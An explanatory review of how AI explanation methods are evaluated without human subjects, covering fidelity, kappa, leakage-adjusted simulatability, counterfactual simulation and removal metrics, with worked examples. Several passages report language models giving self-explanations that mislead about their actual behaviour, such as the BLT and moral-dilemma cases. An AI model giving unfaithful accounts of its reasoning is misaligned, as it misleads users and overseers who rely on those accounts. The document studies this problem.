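# Function-grounded evaluation of explanation methods, and why benchmarks for generative AI tasks are hard to build

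## What function-grounded evaluation is and what it needs

Function-grounded evaluation tests methods that explain AI models. An explanation method takes a model and one of its outputs and returns an explanation of that output, which the evaluation scores with a formal test and no human subjects. It is also called "functionally-grounded" or "functionality-grounded" evaluation. Most of the tests in use were developed for classifiers. Researchers now want to apply them to generative models too, which has proved much harder.

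A classifier assigns an input one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier of film reviews would label "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" either "positive" or "negative". A generative model produces something new, such as a text or an image. A language model summarising the same review might write "A weak story saved by its cast", but many other sentences would be just as good.

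### Forms of explanation

Suppose the classifier labels the review positive and someone asks why. An attribution scores the importance of each part of the input, perhaps +0.7 for "superb", −0.4 for "thin" and close to zero for the other words. (For an image, the scores make a heat map.) A rationale selects some parts of the input as the ones that mattered, such as "the acting is superb", and drops the rest. A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the classifier, such as the rule "positive if the review contains 'superb', 'moving' or 'funny', otherwise negative". Anyone can apply that rule to other reviews. A natural-language explanation is written in prose, such as "The reviewer found the plot weak but cared more about the acting." A self-explanation is a natural-language explanation that a language model writes about its own output.

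The boundaries between these forms are loose. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of function-grounded tests, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) count explanations that only pick out the important features as attributions. They also add two forms. The first explains by concepts, which are higher-level properties the model has learned, such as "praise for a performance". The second explains by examples. The best-known kind is a counterfactual, a version of the input changed so that the output changes too. For instance, "The plot is thin, and the acting is dull" would presumably be classified as negative. Some methods combine forms. LIME, a widely used one, fits a small surrogate model around a single input and takes an attribution from that model.

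### Faithfulness, plausibility and correct outputs

Any of these explanations could be false. The classifier might have learned, through some accident of its training data, that reviews containing the word "but" are positive. The sentence about the reviewer's priorities would then be convincing but false, and the correct explanation would be an absurd-looking attribution that puts all the weight on "but".

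Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Most later authors use these definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse the two properties. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

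Both properties are separate from the quality of the model's own output. The imaginary classifier would mistakenly label "The acting is superb at first, but the film soon collapses" as "positive", and a faithful explanation would still point to "but". For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness tests to avoid using human-labelled correct answers, which reflect what the model should have done. They also want to exclude human judgement of the explanations, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heat map that highlights an odd region of an image. A viewer cannot tell whether the model relied on the wrong region or the explanation method misidentified the region it used.

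Improved user performance doesn't show that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose heat maps highlight random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps, and their decisions would improve, even though the heat maps had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

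Faithfulness is therefore the natural target for a test without people, but it is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the results of these proxies can differ from one task or model to another.

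### Three kinds of evaluation

The term comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that the field judged explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the possible tests into three kinds, from the most expensive and specific to the cheapest and most general.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing the real task. If an explanation method is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the evaluation measures whether doctors diagnose better with it, using explanations written by other people as the baseline. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Subjects may choose the better of two explanations, or say how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. In a third version,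 forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. They are scored on whether their prediction matches that output, even when the model is wrong.

Functionally-grounded evaluation judges a method by a formal definition of interpretability instead of testing it with people. A typical definition is sparsity, by which a model that relies on five factors counts as more interpretable than one that relies on fifty.

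Doshi-Velez and Kim considered function-grounded evaluation most appropriate once someone has validated the formal stand-in, for instance in experiments with human subjects. Later users have largely dropped this condition. In both of their sample experiments, Doshi-Velez and Kim assume in brackets that tests with people have shown that the class of model is interpretable or that the measure of simplicity is the right one. The condition makes sense because they defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms *to a human*. A formula cannot establish that five factors are easier to grasp than fifty, because that is a claim about people. They allowed exceptions for methods that are not yet mature and for cases in which human experiments would be unethical.

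### How the meaning shifted

More recent work defines function-grounded evaluation only by the absence of people. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes functionally-grounded metrics, such as faithfulness and stability, as those that need no user involvement. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025) uses the phrase "quantitative metrics independent of explainees", where XAI stands for explainable AI and explainees are the people who receive explanations. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for generative models, defines function-grounded evaluation as assessing an explanation method against predefined benchmarks. Schneider's example is to classify an object using only the explanation and check whether the result matches the output of the model being explained.

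The tests also changed in what they measure. In 2017, the formal measure was a proxy for human understanding. Schneider's example concerns the model instead, and checks whether the explanation contains enough information to recover what the model did. This is in effect forward simulation without the human subject, so a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim classed as human-grounded is now the standard example of function-grounded evaluation.

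Few explanation methods seem to have met the old condition in the meantime. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those reported a human study, which is 0.7% of the total. That figure is surely too low, because the keyword filter excludes papers that don't mention their user studies in the title or abstract. An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite, covering 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five evaluated with users, which would still leave most methods untested with people.

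Counts of this sort are indirect evidence anyway, because the condition concerned the formal measures and not every single method. Studies that set the measures beside human results bear on it more closely, and their findings are mostly discouraging:

- Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of Shapley values, a standard attribution that divides a model's output among the features of its input. Thirty-seven participants, professional fraud analysts among them, produced 3,735 case reviews. Standard scores, including sparsity and faithfulness, were poor predictors of how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. None of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, though explanations did raise confidence.
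- *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found only weak agreement between automated metrics and human ratings of counterfactual explanations. Combining more metrics often made the prediction of those ratings worse.
- Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran the most controlled test. Two hundred people tried to predict how a simulated AI would classify time series, using highlighted regions that overlapped with the truly decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and even perfect explanations helped only some participants to predict well.

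Baer and colleagues built both the AI and the explanations by hand, so their result is about how the correctness of explanations affects people's understanding, not about how good any real method is. It suggests that large losses of correctness hurt understanding, while the small differences in score between methods in a typical paper may have no effect on it.

These objections don't refute function-grounded evaluation, provided that researchers keep their claims modest. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) want the measure validated with people, while Jacovi and Goldberg want people kept out of the measurement of faithfulness. These demands conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns whether people can understand an explanation and the second concerns whether it is true of the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked that the type of evaluation match the claim. A researcher who claims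 only that an explanation is faithful can leave out human subjects, but then needs another reason to think that the score tracks faithfulness. A researcher who claims that the explanation will help its users still needs to validate the measure with people.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark that tests an explanation against a model's behaviour has five parts. In Schneider's example, applied to the film reviews, they would be:

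1. inputs, here a collection of reviews;
2. a model, here the classifier;
3. an explanation of each output;
4. something to compare the explanation with, here the label that the classifier gave;
5. a scoring rule, here the share of reviews on which the label predicted from the explanation equals the classifier's own.

The result is a fidelity score. Schneider also uses "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, which is a broader concept. For most forms of explanation, the benchmark also needs a predictor, a person or model that reads the explanation and names a label. A surrogate model needs no predictor because it produces labels itself. Some measures need fewer parts. For example, counting the words in an explanation requires no model, so the count cannot show whether the explanation is faithful.

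Researchers have filled the fourth and fifth places in many ways. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and kept the 362 that proposed a new test or a variant of an existing one. These contained more than 400 metrics, which the review sorts into 41 groups. Eighteen groups address faithfulness directly, and twelve address plausibility with formulas instead of asking people. The metrics in the largest group, with 119 references, compare explanations with a dataset for which the right explanation is supposedly known. Those in another group, with 75 references, alter the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and measure the model's response. Eight groups rest on a single paper each. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so most can rank two methods but can't show that either is good enough.

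The 41 groups also cover some types of explanation much better than others. Twenty-five apply to attributions, but the review found published use of only two for natural-language explanations, the form that generative models produce most readily. One checks whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, which a method could achieve while being consistently wrong. The other compares explanations with a dataset of known explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison tends to reflect plausibility when humans wrote the dataset's explanations. They judge that fifteen more groups could be adapted to natural-language explanations, but they found nobody who had done it. Their search closed in January 2025, so the count excludes anything proposed since.

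When the model being explained is generative, prompts are easy to collect and the model still runs. The explanation is less definite, because somebody has to decide which feature of the output it should explain. The parts most in doubt are the reference to compare the explanation with and the rule for scoring the match. Schneider's definition includes a warning that for certain generative tasks, predefined benchmarks may not exist and are difficult to create.

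## Testing whether an explanation reproduces a classifier's output

Schneider's example of a function-grounded test, which tries to recover a classifier's output from an explanation, is simple to run. Suppose a bank's model approves or refuses loans, and an explanation method summarises the model as a rule about income and debt. The evaluator takes five steps:

1. Fix the model and the inputs, here a set of loan applications.
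2. Run the explanation method and collect its explanations.
3. Predict the output for each application from the explanation alone, here by applying the rule.
4. Compare each prediction with the model's output.
5. Report the share of applications on which the two agree.

That share is the fidelity score. If f(x) is the model's output on input x, and g(x) is the prediction made from the explanation, then over n inputs

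fidelity = (number of inputs for which g(x) = f(x)) / n

The test compares the rule's output with the model's, not with the true label. If the model approves a man who later defaults and the rule would have refused him, the test counts a miss, even though the rule was right about him. Conversely, a surrogate can score well on fidelity and still predict poorly. Eshbaugh (2025) showed in *Faithful to What?* that some surrogate models closely matched neural networks that predict numbers, yet predicted the real data worse than a simple linear model trained on that data directly. A high fidelity score is therefore no reason to use the surrogate in place of the model.

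When the output is a probability or some other number, exact matches are rare, so researchers measure the size of the error. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate's outputs account for. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average error, so lower fidelity is better. Anyone comparing scores from two papers has to check whether higher or lower is better in each.

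### Local and global fidelity

The score also depends on which inputs it is measured on. Global fidelity is agreement over the model's whole range of inputs, while local fidelity is agreement on inputs close to the one being explained. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone looking for bias may need to know a model's general patterns, but a rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for that one decision.

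LIME, the method from the previous section that fits a small surrogate around a single input, aims only at local fidelity. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. Applied to a film review, it works like this:

1. Treat the review as a list of words, each of which can be present or absent.
2. Delete random sets of words to make a large number of variants, say 5,000.
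3. Run the classifier on every variant and record the probability it gives to "positive".
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original review.
5. Fit a linear model that uses at most K of the words. The coefficients of those words are the attribution.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where z is a variant and π(z) is its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. For the imaginary classifier that labels a review positive whenever it contains "but", only deleting "but" changes the output, so LIME would correctly put all the weight on that word.

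A surrogate can be perfect in one neighbourhood and wrong in another. For example, a classifier that handles negation would count "not" towards "positive" near "The film is not bad", because deleting it leaves "The film is bad", but towards "negative" near "The film is not good". Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this is true only of a perfect surrogate. One with a global score of 95% could make all its errors around the one applicant who asked for an explanation.

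*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) shows how an explanation of a single decision can fail when applied to other people. The researchers explained positive decisions on three credit datasets, then used the explanations alone to predict the model's decisions on a test set. A false positive was a case that fitted the explanation but did not get a positive decision from the model. LIME's false positive rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%, while every other method tested had a rate of zero. The test is hard on LIME because its explanations are only meant to be accurate for cases similar to the one explained. A method can also easily reach a rate of zero if its explanations are so narrow that they fit hardly anyone except the original applicant.

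Local scores also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Dembinsky and colleagues found that some researchers use real data points near the input while others generate artificial ones. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, measures the error on 50,000 artificial points within a fixed radius. A wider radius could change the same explanation's score, so local scores are comparable only if the neighbourhoods are the same.

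Ribeiro and colleagues mention a problem that a fidelity score may miss. LIME explains images by greying out patches, but no set of patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned images "retro". If the output stays "retro" whichever patches LIME greys out, a surrogate that always predicts "retro" would have perfect local fidelity and explain nothing.

### Agreement by chance

A constant answer can do well on ordinary data too. Suppose the bank's model approves 8 of 10 loans. A rule read off the explanation also approves 8, though not quite the same 8:

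| | Model approves | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule approves | 7 | 1 |
| Rule refuses | 1 | 1 |

The rule agrees with the model on 7 approvals and 1 refusal, so its fidelity score is 80%. But a rule that approves everyone also scores 80%, because it agrees with the model on all 8 approvals.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise by chance if the two sets of answers were unrelated but kept their proportions of approvals and refusals:

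κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The model and the rule each approve 80% of applications. By chance, both would approve in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both would refuse in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.68. Kappa for the rule is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. For the constant answer, p_e is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

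Ten loans are far too few for a real test. If the rule had approved the one loan it correctly refused, kappa would have dropped from 0.375 to about −0.15. When one output is rare, the corrected score depends heavily on the few cases with that output, so the benchmark needs enough of them.

A simpler remedy is to report fidelity separately for each output, which Dembinsky and colleagues list as an existing practice for unbalanced data. The rule reproduces 7 of the 8 approvals (87.5%) and 1 of the 2 refusals (50%). The constant answer reproduces all the approvals and none of the refusals. The figure for refusals is the one that matters to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan.

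Neither remedy helps when an explanation gets the output right for the wrong reason. Suppose the model decides by income, the rule offered as its explanation decides by postcode, and nearly all the high earners in the data live in the same few postcodes. The rule will agree with the model on almost every application, and kappa will be high, though the model ignores postcodes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when a model that anyone can inspect may stand in for a closed one, reports a similar gap between language models: two models could agree in their predictions without agreeing in their attributions. To tell whether the model uses income or postcode, an evaluator needs inputs for which the two would lead to different decisions. Removal tests, which a later section covers, produce such inputs by deleting features, and the counterfactual tests described below use changed or related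 inputs.

### Leakage

A prose explanation can get a perfect score even more easily, by stating the output. Given the sentence "The applicant earns a good salary, so the model approved the loan", any predictor can name the output, even if salary had no effect on the model.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say that an explanation leaks if the predictor can name the model's output from the explanation without seeing the input. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since good explanations often mention what they explain. By their estimate, human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in a dataset of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, where the task is to say how two sentences relate logically. They wanted to know whether the rest of the explanation helps the predictor.

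Their predictor was T5, a small language model which they trained for the purpose. It predicted each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. The second prediction sorts the explanations into a leaking and a non-leaking group. Within each group, the evaluator takes the accuracy with both input and explanation and subtracts the accuracy with the input alone. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the plain average of the two differences:

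LAS = ½ (difference in the non-leaking group + difference in the leaking group)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer. In that group, the predictor is right on 72 cases from the input alone and on all 90 with the explanation, a gain of 0.20. Among the other 10, it is right on 7 from the input alone and on 5 with the explanation, a drop of 0.20. Explanations raise the overall accuracy from 79% to 95%, but the adjusted score is zero because they improved accuracy only where they leaked the answer and reduced it elsewhere.

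In the experiments on commonsense questions, the predictor reached an accuracy of 92.3% with one method's explanations and 90.1% with human explanations. But the method's adjusted score was −1.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.7. On the sentence pairs, the same method would have looked nearly perfect by raw accuracy alone, at 99.97%, but its adjusted score was only 4.3 points.

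The adjustment gives both groups equal weight, however small one of them is, so when 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%. The split also depends on what T5 could guess. To check this, three of the authors took the predictor's role on 600 cases. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), and most of the disagreements were leaks that T5 had missed. The correlation for the effect of individual explanations was weaker (0.29). Some explanations confused T5 but not the human predictors, who could also sometimes predict the output from the input alone when T5 could not.

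Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations. The ratings were little related to the adjusted scores, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked. People seem to like explanations that state the answer, which is another reason not to use ratings as a test of faithfulness.

### Predicting the answer to another question

The second repair is to keep the explanation but change the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls the original test forward simulation and this one counterfactual simulation. The predictor sees the first input, the model's output and the explanation, and must predict the model's output on a changed input. An explanation that merely repeats the first output doesn't help the predictor work out the second.

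In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built such a test for language models. In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that most Moroccans are Muslims and that people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered "no". The explanation was factually sound but misleading about how the model would behave.

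For each explanation, language models wrote six or ten related questions. A predictor then judged whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically implied an answer to each new question, and questions with no implied answer were dropped. Simulation precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matched the model's actual answer. Simulation generality measures how varied those questions are, which penalises explanations that apply only to near-copies of the original question. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the two measures.

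Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions about general knowledge and on choices between two replies to a post. Precision was 77 to 84% on the yes/no questions and 85 to 93% on the choices. They call about 80% low for a task with only two possible answers, where random guessing would get 50%. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, with correlations of about 0.01 to 0.02. To check the measure, they made the model defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which shows that the test can at least detect very bad explanations.

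The test's weak point is the predictor's judgement of what an explanation implies. For example, Chen and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans implies anything about whether turtles outlive sharks. Kappa between human annotators was 0.50 on the yes/no questions and 0.27 on the choices between replies. GPT-4 agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.30), so it is a reasonable but imprecise substitute for them.

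Precision also lacks a baseline of predictions made without an explanation, which Hase and colleagues included. Many readers could guess GPT-4's answer to a question about pork belly without help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds this baseline by having people and language models predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The paper notes that the improvement can be close to zero simply because the first predictions were already accurate, and that it is negative when explanations mislead.

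### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combined the counterfactual test with a correction for the first round. Their normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor gets 80% of the answers right without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30, meaning the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means the explanation allows perfect prediction, 0 means it makes no difference, and a negative score means it makes predictions worse. The formula has the same form as kappa, but its baseline is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation instead of a calculated rate of chance agreement. Like kappa, it becomes unstable when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 96%, an improvement of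 one percentage point gives a score of 0.25.

Mayne and colleagues objected that some counterfactuals written by language models test things the explanation does not cover. If a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, a predictor cannot use that explanation to work out what the model would say about a pea and a dollar bill, because the answer depends on what weight the model assigns to the bill. Editing one feature at a time can also produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. They therefore mostly used pairs of real records that differ in at most two features.

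The questions came from seven datasets: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, staff leaving a company, bank marketing, and generated moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, each with an original question and a counterfactual one. Eighteen language models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models, some of them among the eighteen, served as predictors. They saw the original question, the model's answer and the counterfactual question, and predicted the model's answer to that question once without the explanation and once with it.

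Self-explanations raised accuracy in all 18 cases, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11 to 37%. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in its family, scored lowest, but Gemma 3 4B, also a small model, scored highest, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but size had no clear effect among the proprietary models.

NSG varied widely between tasks and models. Across all models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% there. Even a perfect predictor could not have reached 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. By running the questions repeatedly, Mayne and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B. Its actual score was 35.6%, so much of the shortfall has a cause other than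 inconsistent answers.

They also counted an explanation as "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong when given it. The rate ranged from about 6% for the best models to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes reversed, it swerved, so the explanation was clearly misleading. But the count also includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation. Some cases may just have been hard to predict, so these rates could overstate the harm that explanations did.

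### How much of the gain is about the model

A good score might only partly reflect how well an explanation captures the model's reasons. Without explanations, all five predictors predicted too many changes in the model's answers. When the model gave the same answer twice, they wrongly predicted a different one in 17 to 39% of cases without explanations and 12 to 20% with them. An explanation would therefore have improved the score somewhat just by making the predictor more likely to predict the same answer again.

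Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better in every family, with an average NSG of 30.2 to 35.9%, against 28.0 to 33.2% for the substitutes. The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

The difference is statistically reliable but small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. A substitute explanation written by a different model still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of what the predictors learned must therefore have been information about the case that any capable model could have given them, such as which symptoms usually point to heart disease. This information still helps someone predict the model, but it is weak evidence that the explanation describes how this particular model reached its answer.

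Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged access in a different way in *Would this change your answer?* and did not find it. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model, when trained on the other's behaviour, predicted it as well as the other model did. This suggests that a model can learn to predict itself from the same evidence an outsider would use. It doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues, who tested untrained explanations and included larger models.

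The results also depend on the predictor. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations improved accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors and by about 5 for the two stronger ones. The difference remains after normalising, as the published accuracies imply an NSG of about 34% with Qwen 3 32B as the predictor and about 23% with Gemini 3 Flash.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a stronger predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, on odd behaviour found mostly in real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The predictor read the conversation and estimated whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Adding the output of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features did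 not improve its estimates. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in writing, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. A gain measured with a weak predictor may therefore disappear with a better one, so a published score means little unless the predictor is named.

All seven of Mayne and colleagues' main tasks are binary choices, so a predictor given the first answer only has to decide whether the second will be the same. In an appendix, they also tested questions about social stereotypes that had three possible answers. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each on the main tasks. The low scores may be due to the subject rather than the third option, since scores on the moral dilemmas were also low. Even with three options, the model still picks from a short list. Mayne and colleagues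 describe extending the test to free text as an open problem, which a later section takes up.

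## Testing an explanation by removing what it marks as important

In a removal test, which needs no predictor, the evaluator removes the features that an explanation marks as important, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. In the earlier loan example, hiding the postcode would not change the output of a model that decides by income, so the test would show that an explanation based on postcode is wrong.

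These tests suit attributions and rationales, because both single out parts of the input. They usually track the probability that the classifier gives to its original label, which can move long before the label itself changes. (Generated text has no such label, and a later section covers the score that replaces it.)

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Take "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" again. Suppose a classifier gives it a probability of 0.90 of being positive. This classifier responds both to praise and, like the earlier one, to the word "but". One explanation method offers rationale A, "the acting is superb". Another offers rationale B, the two words "but" and "superb". The evaluator scores the text that remains after deleting each rationale, and then each rationale alone. The scores are invented:

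| | Text without the rationale | Score | Rationale alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The plot is thin, but" | 0.60 | "the acting is superb" | 0.88 |
| B | "The plot is thin, the acting is" | 0.35 | "but superb" | 0.50 |

Comprehensiveness is the score on the full input minus the score with the rationale removed. It is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for A and 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 for B. Higher is better, so B is better on this measure.

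Sufficiency is the score on the full input minus the score on the rationale alone. It is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 for A and 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for B. Despite the name, lower is better, so A does better.

Comprehensiveness measures whether the rationale includes everything the model needed. Rationale A fails because removing it leaves "but" in the text. Sufficiency measures whether the rationale alone is enough for the model to reach the same output. Rationale B arguably ought to pass this test too, since it contains both words that the classifier responds to. Its poor score may only reflect that "but superb" is a very strange film review, and unnatural input is a problem for all removal tests.

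DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a benchmark of seven text datasets. They read a negative comprehensiveness as a warning, because it means the model became more confident when its supposed reasons were removed. To score an attribution, they used its highest-scoring words as the rationale. The result depends on how many words are included, and a rationale that includes the whole text always has a perfect sufficiency of 0. They therefore averaged each metric over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

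The film-review experiment compared three attributions of one classifier with a random ranking of the words. The attributions were LIME; the gradient, which measures how strongly the output changes when each word is changed very slightly; and attention weights, the numbers the model uses to combine words. The last column shows the agreement with words people marked as evidence.

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people |
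|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

The random row is the baseline for the others. Removing words at random already lowers the score by 0.058, so only the remaining 0.129 of LIME's 0.187 counts in its favour. The table also shows that faithfulness and plausibility can differ in real data. Ranking the three real methods by comprehensiveness gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by agreement with people, and LIME agrees with people hardly more than a random ranking does.

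### Deletion and insertion curves

With images, evaluators usually remove the important parts step by step and draw a curve of the model's output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such curves for heat maps. For the deletion curve, the evaluator removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the original label against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, because the probability drops sharply early on if the heat map has ranked the pixels well.

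Suppose the probability starts at 0.90 and the evaluator removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. The probability falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0 with one heat map, and to 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0 with another. If the points are joined with straight lines, the areas under the lines are about 0.23 and 0.54, so the first heat map is better.

The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, and here a larger area under the curve is better. Deletion is a gradual form of comprehensiveness, and insertion is a gradual form of sufficiency.

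Removing pixels requires choosing what to replace them with. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that when they added an oval region to a plain canvas, a classifier might label it a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which also raised the scores of all the methods they compared. For deletion, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred patch contained.

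*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp heat maps do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because deletion starts from the real image, whereas the paper's version of insertion starts from a black image that resembles no real input. But deletion also moves away from the real image, and none of it is left by the end of the curve. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stopped after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, while most use all of them. Areas under curves that stop at different points aren't comparable.

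### Infidelity

All the metrics so far depend only on which features come first. Infidelity tests whether the numbers in an attribution are right. If "superb" has +0.35, removing it should lower the score by 0.35. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change that the attribution predicts and the change that the evaluator observes, so lower is better. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as

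infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where φ is the attribution, I is a random change to the input x, and E is the average over such changes. The product I·φ is the predicted drop, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the observed one.

Suppose an attribution of the film review gives +0.35 to "superb", +0.15 to "but" and nothing to the other words. The evaluator removes each of the two words separately, then both together:

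| Removed | Predicted drop | Observed drop | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| "but" | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| both | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |

Infidelity is 0.0025, and no other pair of numbers would give a lower value on these three removals. The separate drops add up to 0.40, but removing both words causes a drop of 0.55, because each word partly makes up for the absence of the other. An attribution that adds up one number per word cannot represent this interaction.

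The score also depends on which changes the evaluator makes. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods are each the best possible explanation under some choice of changes. The gradient is best when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, while Shapley values are best when groups of features are removed at random in a certain way. A benchmark's designer may therefore determine which method scores best without realising it. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses very little information when their neighbours are still there.

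The metrics can conflict even when measurements are exact. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a small model with four features. If its score on the full input is 1.00, removing one feature at a time lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. But each of the last two features can compensate for the loss of the other, and removing both lowers the score by 0.95.

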